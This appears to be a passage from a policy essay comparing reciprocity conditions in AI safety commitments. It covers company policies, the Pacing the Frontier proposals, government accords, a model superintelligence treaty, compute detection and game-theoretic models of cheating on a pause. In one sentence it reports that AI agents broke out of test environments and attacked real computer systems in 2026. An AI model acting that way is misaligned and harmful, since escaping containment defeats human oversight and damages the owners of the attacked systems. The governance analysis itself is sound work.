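An appendix to Anthropic's new policy contains promises that depend explicitly on competitors. Two of them could delay a model, but they apply only when Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or, if it is in the lead, is about to have one. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI's contribution to research has probably helped to double the pace of progress. Anthropic defines doubling as two years' normal progress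 in one. If effective computing power normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year to meet that definition.

| Situation when Anthropic has a highly capable model | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
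| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it does |
| Competitors are close or ahead, and at least one is careless | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the promise in the second row, even if all the others are careful, just as a single outsider could release states from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907. A separate promise applies when a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic would then make a significant effort to match it, but would not necessarily delay anything.

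The two companies' policies also differ in what happens when a rival's safety practices are uncertain. OpenAI must confirm that a rival has been careless before relaxing its own safeguards, so they stay in place if it is unsure. Anthropic's second promise applies only when it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful, and without that evidence it is free to continue. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information to know which situation it is in. The difference could matter a great deal because competitors keep much of their safety work secret.

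Anthropic has added some procedural restraints. It promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic justifies continuing partly by arguing that rivals would create much of that risk anyway, the report must compare Anthropic's safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and an independent trust that helps govern the company must approve the report. These steps may make the argument embarrassing to use, but they do not forbid it.

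The policy is even easier to change. The board can amend it after consulting the trust, and Anthropic only has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect, without the notice period required for leaving the CWC. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, and its policy page, updated on 2 December, still listed the July version as current (Anthropic, 2026).

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

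In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticised Anthropic for abandoning earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic, replied in effect that the commitments had been a mistake. He thought ambitious public goals would work better than fixed promises. He had not worked at the company when it made the commitments.

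People also disagreed about what the original promise had been. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant pointed out that earlier writing about such commitments had discussed "escape clauses" and relied on government action to make them work. Another answered that promising to delay "if needed" would be a strange way to say that a company would delay only if others did too.

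The exceptions of 2023 and 2024 partly support the first view, because they show that Anthropic had always expected to reconsider if a rival was reckless enough. But the promise applied in all other cases. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay in only two situations, and it has to find evidence that it is in one of them.

Britain at first refused to join the Protocol before other signatories did, then joined with a retaliation reservation. Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. From October 2024 to February 2026, it had a duty with a similar reservation. Now, unless it is clearly ahead, its duty to delay a highly capable model begins only when all its relevant competitors are careful.

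State law has not removed these conditions. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but each company writes its own and may amend it. Anthropic and OpenAI both use separate documents to meet such requirements, so a promise in their older policies does not automatically become a legal duty.

### Offers to slow down together

Some AI company leaders have said they would slow down if others did. OpenAI's 2018 charter contained an early version of this idea, under which the company would stop competing with a careful project that had similar values, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AI that surpassed humans at most economically valuable work. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in an interview at Davos that he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country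 also paused.

More concrete offers followed in September, after a summer in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and attacked real computer systems. On 9 September, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, reported that OpenAI was calling for restraint. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed slowing the rate at which companies improve their models, in three steps:

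1. Each company gives independent evaluators continuing access to its work, similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with some means of verifying it.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and asked governments to require other companies to match it. The evaluators could see whether a company was slowing down, but their presence would not slow development. The second step could slow it, but depends on what rivals do. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead".

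Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that his company would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). He also accepted that putting safety first would involve a sacrifice (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). By Berkowitz's count, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace by the end of that Saturday (*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

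Competition law, however, makes it hard to turn an endorsement into an agreement. Rivals that agree to hold back their products may look like a cartel, whatever their motives, so Amodei wanted the American government to grant an exemption. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised another objection, that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf did not think the industry should be trusted to regulate itself.

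On 29 September six companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The rivals agreed to the same terms, but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up those terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

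Anthropic then took a step that did not depend on its rivals. On 30 November it announced that it had delayed its newest model's public release by six weeks and limited employees' use of it because its safeguards were not yet good enough. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei was prepared to extend the delay if the company was not satisfied by January. The company will also experiment with waiting two weeks before using a new model to train later ones.

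The delay is evidence that a company may hold back on its own even when its policy doesn't require it to. But six weeks is short, and Anthropic can end the delay at any time. In the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. That promise does not mention competitors, but it depends entirely on what the company believes.

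Amodei also proposed a federal law that would require independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. An American company would then have to slow down whether or not its American rivals did, but a foreign company would not. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) endorses Amodei's answer to this concern, which is that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. On this view the law need not wait for China, but its supporters might change their minds if the American lead disappeared. Anthropic plans to publish a fuller policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

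### What governments have agreed

The most important statement by rival governments came on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government made this depend on what the other did. But the statement is not a treaty and has no means of verification. It also leaves open how far AI may shape the warnings and advice a president would act on.

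The United States had already adopted this policy without China's agreement in 2022, when it joined Britain and France in declaring that humans would remain in control of every action critical to a decision to use their nuclear weapons. China later agreed to the limit in the Lima statement.

The two governments have since discussed wider limits. After meeting Xi in May 2026, President Trump said they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI, according to *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026), written for an institute that supports the president. In September the two governments took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which may prevent a misunderstanding but does not limit what either country builds. Amodei welcomed this in his second essay.

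Negotiations on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, are more formal. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose separate protocols restrict arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Since 2024, a group of government experts has worked from a rolling text, as the negotiators of the CWC did. The 2025 drafts would forbid autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with the laws of war, and would require appropriate human judgement and control over all other autonomous weapons.

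The drafts do not make these duties depend on an enemy's conduct. They contain no terms for joining or leaving, because they are only "elements of an instrument" and governments had not agreed whether that instrument should be binding. The group was mandated to report to the CCW's review conference in November 2026. Its members work by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. In December 2024, 166 states voted for further talks in the UN General Assembly, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

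If governments did turn the text into a new CCW protocol, it would be subject to the parent treaty's conditions. A protocol takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it, and no particular state has to be among them. It binds its parties towards one another even if a non-party is fighting in the same war. It protects a non-party only if that state accepts and applies the rules and notifies the depositary, which is close to the condition that Spain attached to the Geneva Protocol in 1929. A state may leave on a year's notice, but if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the fighting and any occupation are over, so it can avoid being bound during a war only by giving notice at least a year before the war begins.

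Britain has suggested something broader but less definite. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" under which countries would agree that humans must keep control of AI. It would also cover disclosing risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham hopes to negotiate it in 2027, when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies. It is still only a proposal, with no terms for countries that break it or leave. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law on AI, so Britain's own rules may have to wait for other governments.

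### A treaty against superintelligence, and a threat instead of one

Researchers have drafted much stricter rules than any government has proposed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a model treaty to stop the development of superhuman AI. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that considers such AI likely to be catastrophic. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used to train AI and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. Because the members would not trust one another, inspectors would track the specialised chips that training requires. People could keep using existing AI systems that were safe.

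MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sets out the draft's fifteen articles and a possible path to adoption. A separate version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It), accompanies a book by two of the institute's leaders. Its drafters present it as an illustration and say they are not experts in international law.

Reciprocity matters most at the start of this scheme. The United States and China lead the coalition, so either could keep it from starting by refusing to join. Once in force, the ban would be closer to the CWC than to the Protocol. If someone else tried to build superintelligence, a party would still not be free to do so. The other parties would respond with "protective actions", starting with measures such as sanctions and, as a last resort, including force.

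Non-parties would face the same measures, since a superintelligence built outside the treaty would be just as dangerous to its members. This goes well beyond the CWC, which restricts trade with non-parties but does not authorise anyone to attack their chemical plants. The annotated draft allows withdrawal, but a departing state would be expected to help inspectors establish that it could not build dangerous AI afterwards. It would therefore not regain the freedom that a state regains by leaving the CWC.

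*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the major powers already deter one another from trying to dominate the world through AI, because each could sabotage a rival's project. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They called this deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival making such an attempt could begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres.

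Nobody joins this arrangement or promises anything, so it has no rules on entry or exit. Restraint depends entirely on how rivals would respond, as it did when Churchill and Roosevelt threatened in 1942 to answer gas attacks in kind. Here, though, a state would try to disable its rival's project before it succeeded, rather than build a superintelligence of its own.

Both schemes therefore rely on coercion, but they differ over who may decide to use it. The model treaty gives governments an agreed limit, measured in computing power, and inspectors to establish whether someone has crossed it. Under the deterrence scheme, each government judges for itself when a rival's ordinary progress has become a bid for dominance. The deterrence paper suggests that governments agree on the steps of escalation and allow some inspection, which would reduce the risk of a mistaken attack and give the scheme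 some features of a treaty.

Of the texts below, only California's law is binding, and it leaves each company to write its own conditions.

| Text | Status | Does the limit depend on others? | Where the condition applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Voluntary | No, but each company sets its own limits | None |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Company policy | Yes: a rival's high-risk release may lead to weaker safeguards | Breach |
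| Google DeepMind's framework, February 2025 version | Company policy, since revised | Yes: adoption might depend on the rest of the industry | Entry |
| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | Company policy | Yes: promises to delay require a clear lead or careful competitors | Entry; the first promise also ends with the lead |
| California's law, in force 2026 | Binding on large developers | No, but a company's own framework may | None in the law itself |
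| White House accord, 2026 | Voluntary | Six companies signed together; no legal duty | None that is enforceable |
| Amodei's plan, 2026 | Proposal; Anthropic has adopted the first step | First step no, second and third yes | Entry |
| US–China statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Political statement | Not in its wording | None |
| Autonomous weapons text, 2025 drafts | Draft without an agreed legal form | Not in the draft; a CCW protocol would protect only non-parties that also complied | Circle of states |
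| Manchester Compact, 2026 | Proposal | Yes: it needs other governments' agreement | Entry |
| Scher and colleagues' model treaty, 2025 | Proposal by researchers | Yes at the start, but a violation releases nobody | Entry |
| *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025 | Proposal by researchers | Wholly: restraint rests on threatened sabotage | Breach |

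## Whether AI limits could drop their reciprocity conditions

Researchers who want limits on AI already cite the CWC, mainly for its inspections. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system to stop anyone training AI with more than an agreed amount of computing power, and uses the CWC as one of its four models. It compares AI chips to the ingredients of nerve gas, which also have legitimate uses, and would copy the OPCW's declarations, site visits and challenge inspections. A draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also borrows principles from the CWC. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) names several more authors who draw on the CWC when discussing military AI.

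Other sources are more cautious. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed treaty, cites the chemical and biological conventions as evidence that governments have done similar things before, but warns against concluding that the proposal is normal or easy. *AI and Arms Control* reports a stronger objection from sceptics, who expect a general-purpose technology with countless civilian uses to be exceptionally hard to control.

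The CWC's parties accepted inspection and also gave up the right to respond in kind to a violation. Both are part of the precedent, but it is not obvious what the equivalent right would be for AI.

### What retaliation in kind would mean

Two governments might agree to stop training AI systems above a certain size. If one then discovered that the other had secretly continued, it could restart its own halted training run, deploy a system it had already trained but had promised not to use, or attack the rival's project by hacking its computers or bombing its data centres.

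Restarting the run and deploying the system resemble the retaliation that governments after 1925 reserved the right to use, because the victim does what the agreement forbids. Attacking the project is more like answering gas with missiles, as the United States did in Syria. An AI treaty could therefore forbid retaliation in kind and still allow force, as MIRI's model treaty does by accepting narrow cyber and military operations as a last resort.

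What counts as retaliation in kind also depends on what the treaty bans. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) distinguish agreements that restrict access to a technology, ban the production of a weapon, limit its numbers or regulate its use. The Protocol regulated only use, so an army could keep gas shells and fire them within hours of an attack. A ban on developing advanced AI would leave a party that complied with no finished system to deploy. That party could only retaliate by restarting training, which might take months to produce anything useful.

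### How much a reply in kind would add

By 1991 chemical shells offered the United States little that its other weapons could not. AI may be different, because a rival with much more capable AI might design better weapons, break into computer networks and pull ahead economically, and a larger conventional army would not help much against most of that. There is also no obvious equivalent of the gas mask, which lets soldiers survive a chemical attack without retaliating.

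*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause as a game between two countries. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances and the other does nothing, the cheat gets 3.2 and the victim 0.6. A victim that discovers the cheating in time can restart its own programme, which returns both countries to the race.

Restarting raises the victim's payoff by only 0.4 but lowers the cheat's by 2.2, so the threat to restart matters more than restarting itself. If p is the chance that cheating is discovered in time, the cheat's expected payoff is 3.2 − 2.2p. Cheating stops being worthwhile when this falls to 2.5, which happens when p is about 32 per cent. Inspectors could therefore miss two violations in three and still deter a rational government. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the 32 per cent is not an estimate for any real agreement.

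The threat to restart is also the only punishment in this game. Without it, a cheater would get a payoff of 3.2 whether or not anyone noticed. Governments that gave up retaliation in kind under AI limits would therefore need another penalty for cheating.

### A capability that is paused, not destroyed

Under the CWC, states destroyed their chemical weapons while inspectors watched, and the right to retaliate became less useful as the stocks shrank. An AI pause, by contrast, would leave most of the capability in place. Data centres would keep serving customers, researchers would keep their knowledge, and anyone with a copy of a trained model could store it cheaply.

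Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call the unused capacity a "compute overhang". If an agreement that relied only on monitoring collapsed, its members could immediately switch large numbers of chips to forbidden work. The resulting race might be faster and more dangerous than the one the agreement had stopped.

The overhang can also grow. In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind the leader, and the world's computing power doubles every six months. If the leader alone stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it learns much of what it knows by copying the leader, and would have less to copy as the gap closed. If both stopped for a year and the follower then began to cheat, it would need only 8.6 months, because it would have more computing power. After a two-year pause, it would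 need 5.7 months. The leader would still appear six months ahead, but would have less than half of the original 12 months to respond.

Shorter warning requires more intensive monitoring, which eventually costs more than the pause is worth. With Gan's chosen costs, that happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

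An unconditional ban on AI therefore becomes less workable over time, whereas one on gas became more workable. A treaty could slow this by limiting the production of new chips, or by moving existing chips to monitored sites and switching some of them off.

Aarne and Petrie also consider chips with built-in devices that would block forbidden computations. This comes closer to destroying the capability, but if one country found a way round the devices, its rival's chips would still be restricted, and the cheat could build up a lead while the rival worked out how to unlock its own. Their analysis supports keeping retaliation in kind available. They conclude that an agreement based on monitoring would probably be more stable, because each side could quit as soon as it caught the other cheating.

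### How soon anyone would notice

Unlike a gas attack, which leaves casualties and often bomb fragments that a laboratory can test, a secret training run injures nobody, so inspectors would have to look for the computers. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how small a data centre must be to be hard to find. They measured size by computing power, expressed as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip.

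| Size in H100s | Approximate power use | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment unusually large for the building; satellites can usually find it |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

The table's figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they thought the largest would be difficult to hide. Their figure for satellites is based on one study of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

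Sales records help limit what a government could hide. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

Whether this is good enough depends heavily on the limit. The model treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. If each H100 performs a plausible 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 1,000 of them would reach that limit in 29 days, at a site that could look like a hospital from above. Two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷ operations, which would take the same site about 80 years, though a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips could do it in under ten months. Inspectors would find the higher limit much easier to enforce, but better algorithms will gradually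 let developers build dangerous systems with less computing power.

Developers can also divide training among many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) notes that this makes physical searches less useful, but that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still expose a violation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research itself, including several for finding covert projects.

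Slow and uncertain detection makes retaliation more attractive, because a victim may learn of the cheating with little time left to respond. But it also makes a retaliation condition more dangerous. Cryptocurrency mines, for example, use electricity about as steadily as AI data centres. A government that mistook one for a secret training site might believe it was free to restart its own programme, and its rival would then have real evidence of a violation. The Iran–Iraq war showed how hard it can be to establish who broke a ban first, even with bombs and injured soldiers to examine.

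### What a country outside the treaty could gain

A country that stayed out of the CWC could keep its chemical weapons, but these would not make it a great power, whereas a country outside an AI treaty might overtake all the members. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement among China and the NATO countries in which an outsider acquires enough chips to train a system as large as the treaty allows. Because the fastest construction of a major AI data centre so far took about four months, Finke recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice so that they could stay ahead. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

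Outsiders would have trouble getting the chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them, and three companies make the specialised memory. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a factory for such chips today. If the countries that host these companies joined the treaty, they could stop supplying outsiders, and members would then have to worry mainly about chips that outsiders already owned.

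An outsider that depends on copying would also slow down once the leaders stopped. In Gan's model, the follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress by copying. That figure is based on assumptions about how long catching up takes, not on measurements of any country. The comparison with gas is therefore weakest if the United States or China stays out, and stronger if both join and only countries with few chips stay out.

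### What could replace self-help

The CWC gave victims inspections, protective equipment and collective sanctions in place of retaliation. Research on AI agreements has paid less attention to what victims would get instead of retaliation. Koopmanschap and Barten explicitly leave open what should happen after inspectors find a violation.

Finke writes that governments could respond to a violation by imposing sanctions or taking the case to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. Alternatively, the members could share control of digital keys to one another's AI data centres, so that any of them could stop a violator's computers by withholding its own key. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a similar system, in which chips would stop working if an authority revoked their licences.

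Shared keys would let members punish a violation much faster than the CWC allows. But the keys would also let a member threaten to shut down an honest rival's computers during an unrelated dispute. Aarne and Petrie discuss a related risk, that a few governments could hold the whole system hostage by refusing to renew its rules. Finke assumes such keys will not be available and expects the main penalty for a great power to be damage to its reputation.

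Gan's payoffs allow a rough estimate of how large a penalty must be to replace retaliation. A successful cheater gains 0.7 more than by cooperating. If inspectors caught 70 per cent of cheaters in time, a penalty of 1.0 would cancel that gain. If they caught only 32 per cent, the penalty would have to be about 2.2, which is what the threat to restart already provides. With better inspection, fairly weak sanctions could therefore replace retaliation.

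Governments have not been building such institutions recently. Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight and that independent verification has declined for thirty years. The United States and China have only begun to talk, agreeing in September 2026 to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

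### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows how these considerations fit together. Suppose a state must decide whether to keep a right to reply in kind. It should keep the right if

q × G > K + r × H

Here q is the chance that a rival cheats, and G is the loss the state would avoid by replying in kind. K is the cost of staying ready to reply, which for AI might mean reserving chips and keeping a research team together. Staying ready also raises the risk that the agreement breaks down, because each side can see that the other is prepared to quit. This added risk is r, and H is the harm a breakdown would do.

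The numbers below are invented, and their units are arbitrary. K is 1 and r is 0.02 throughout.

| Example | q | G | H | q × G | K + r × H | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply adds little | 0.05 | 10 | 50 | 0.5 | 2 | Drop the right |
| Reply adds a lot | 0.05 | 200 | 50 | 10 | 2 | Keep it |
| Reply adds a lot, but a breakdown would be disastrous | 0.05 | 200 | 1,000 | 10 | 21 | Drop it |
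| Reply adds a lot, but cheating is unlikely | 0.005 | 200 | 50 | 1 | 2 | Drop it |

The top row resembles gas in 1991, when governments had other ways to respond. A government that expects AI to decide which country is most powerful would see itself in the second row. With those values of q, K, r and H, it should keep the right whenever G is more than 40. It could still change its mind if it came either to fear the race itself or to trust that its rival would not cheat.

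The model's largest omission is deterrence. It holds q fixed, but a rival may be more likely to cheat if it expects no reply. Suppose that giving up the right would double the chance of cheating from 0.05 to 0.1, and that the state would lose 40 if cheating went unanswered. Keeping the right would then prevent a further expected loss of 0.05 × 40, or 2. Even in the top row, the total benefit of keeping it would be 2.5 and the loss only 2, so the state should keep the right.

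The model also assumes that the state discovers the cheating in time. If it did so in only one case in ten, the expected benefit in the second row would fall from 10 to 1, and the right would not be worth keeping.

G and H are also not independent. If a race is likely to end in catastrophe, replying in kind adds to the danger, so G should be smaller when H is very large. The rival is making the same calculation and may interpret readiness to restart as preparation for a race. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a related danger, in which a state attacks first because it fears what a rival would do with a decisive advantage in AI. The model based on G and H also ignores countries outside the agreement and the option of withdrawing from it.

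### The case for keeping a condition

The usual argument for reciprocity is that whoever leads in AI gains too much for anyone to hold back alone. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. josefely (2026) also argues in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* that a one-sided slowdown does not work. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect China to reject any agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten trade restrictions to obtain a mutual agreement.

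These arguments mostly concern whether to join. Aarne and Petrie's model shows why a state might also want a condition after joining. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and the value of winning a race at U. The chance that a race ends in catastrophe is c, and the chance that the first to cheat goes on to win is w. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. Cheating is worthwhile if

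U × (1 − c) × w > 1

If a government values victory (U) at 1.5 and c is 10 per cent, it should cheat only if its chance of winning (w) is more than 74 per cent. If it values victory at 2, a 56 per cent chance is enough. Aarne and Petrie think that good monitoring would keep w close to 50 per cent, because the victim would soon abandon the agreement and race too. If the victim could not respond this way, the cheat might be almost certain to win. With w at 1 and U at 1.5, cheating would be worth 1.35, and the agreement would fail.

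One reply is that other penalties can also reduce w. Sanctions, a shutdown of the cheat's chips or an attack on its data centres would all make victory less likely, and none requires the victim to build the forbidden system.

A leader may also need its rival's cooperation less than it seems. In Gan's scenario, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race. It falls to 27 per cent if both pause for 12 months and do safety research, and to 29 per cent if only the leader does. The follower's restraint therefore reduces the risk by just two percentage points in the first year. After that, the leader would lose its position if it continued to wait alone. The catastrophe figures are assumptions, and the result also depends on the generous assumption that the first country to finish developing advanced AI ends the danger from the other's project. Still, a country with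 a year's lead could accept a short unconditional pause at little risk to its position.

### When the banned system endangers its builder

MIRI sees the danger differently. Article I of the draft treaty that accompanies its leaders' book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares any country outside the treaty creating even one superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange. If that is right, a country that answers a rival's superintelligence project with its own only creates a second way for everyone to die, so it should try to stop the rival instead.

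Aarne and Petrie's inequality supports this argument when the risk is high enough. If U × (1 − c) is less than 1, cheating is not worthwhile even for a country certain to win. With U at 1.5, this happens once c, the chance of catastrophe, exceeds one-third. (They give the threshold as 1/U, which would be two-thirds, but their inequality implies 1 − 1/U.) The same reasoning applies to a victim considering whether to restart.

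But the argument weakens deterrence. Gan also ran the game with the scenario's own risks, which are 2.3 per cent if both countries keep a three-year pause and 80 per cent if they race from the start. With those risks, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, even after discovering that the follower had cheated. The follower can foresee this, so the threat to restart does not deter it, however good the monitoring. The threat becomes believable only after about six months, when safety research has made a race less dangerous. A right to retaliate would therefore not deter cheating in the first months, when a race is most dangerous, so some other response would have to be ready from the first day.

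The main objection is that governments may disagree about the risk. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent may cheat, while one that puts it at 50 per cent feels unable to respond. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that their model treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. Most governments would probably prefer defeat to extinction, which makes a gamble on racing somewhat more tempting than the model suggests.

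Nobody knows exactly how capable an AI system must be before it threatens its owner. A system just short of superintelligence might give its owner a large military advantage without posing that threat. The argument against retaliation is therefore much stronger for a ban on superintelligence than for limits on systems such as AI that finds weaknesses in computer networks. It may be strongest for the promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. If China let a machine decide when to launch, the United States would gain little by doing the same, and both would face a greater risk of accidental war.

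### A condition on entry only

A treaty could take effect only once the United States, China and perhaps the main chip-producing countries had joined, and then bind its members unconditionally. A violation would lead to inspections and penalties but would not release the other members from the ban. The model treaty by Scher and colleagues comes close to this design, as does the bargain between Washington and Moscow that helped produce the CWC's ban.

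This would answer the objection that no country can safely hold back alone, at least when the treaty begins. It would also prevent a false alarm or a minor violation from ending the agreement. Aarne and Petrie assume in their model that any detected cheating ends the agreement, but they recognise that real cases would range from a refused inspection to a secret data centre. They suggest that a violator could rebuild trust by temporarily accepting more intrusive inspections, which is possible only if the other side has not already resumed the restricted work.

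A condition on entry has the drawback of giving each required country a veto. The CWC's negotiators avoided this, but an AI treaty probably could not, since an agreement without the United States or China would leave out one of the two countries it most needed to restrain. The country that is ahead has less reason to join. Aarne and Petrie point out that its rival could offer it concessions to join, while Goldstein and Salib would rely more on threats.

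Withdrawal is the harder problem. A victim that may not retaliate in kind can still give notice and withdraw from the treaty, as under the CWC, but with AI it might not have enough time. In Gan's example, a follower that starts to cheat two years into a pause catches up with the leader in 5.7 months. Even if the leader discovered the cheating immediately, Finke's four-month notice period would leave it only 1.7 months before the follower caught up.

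With the original monitoring costs, Gan's results imply that the pause is worth keeping only while the follower's catch-up time is at least 6.9 months plus any delay before the leader can restart. A four-month notice period raises that threshold to 10.9 months, and the follower's catch-up time falls below it within the first six months of the pause. If withdrawal were the only answer to cheating, the notice period would have to be much shorter, but that would also make it easier for a government to leave because of a false alarm.
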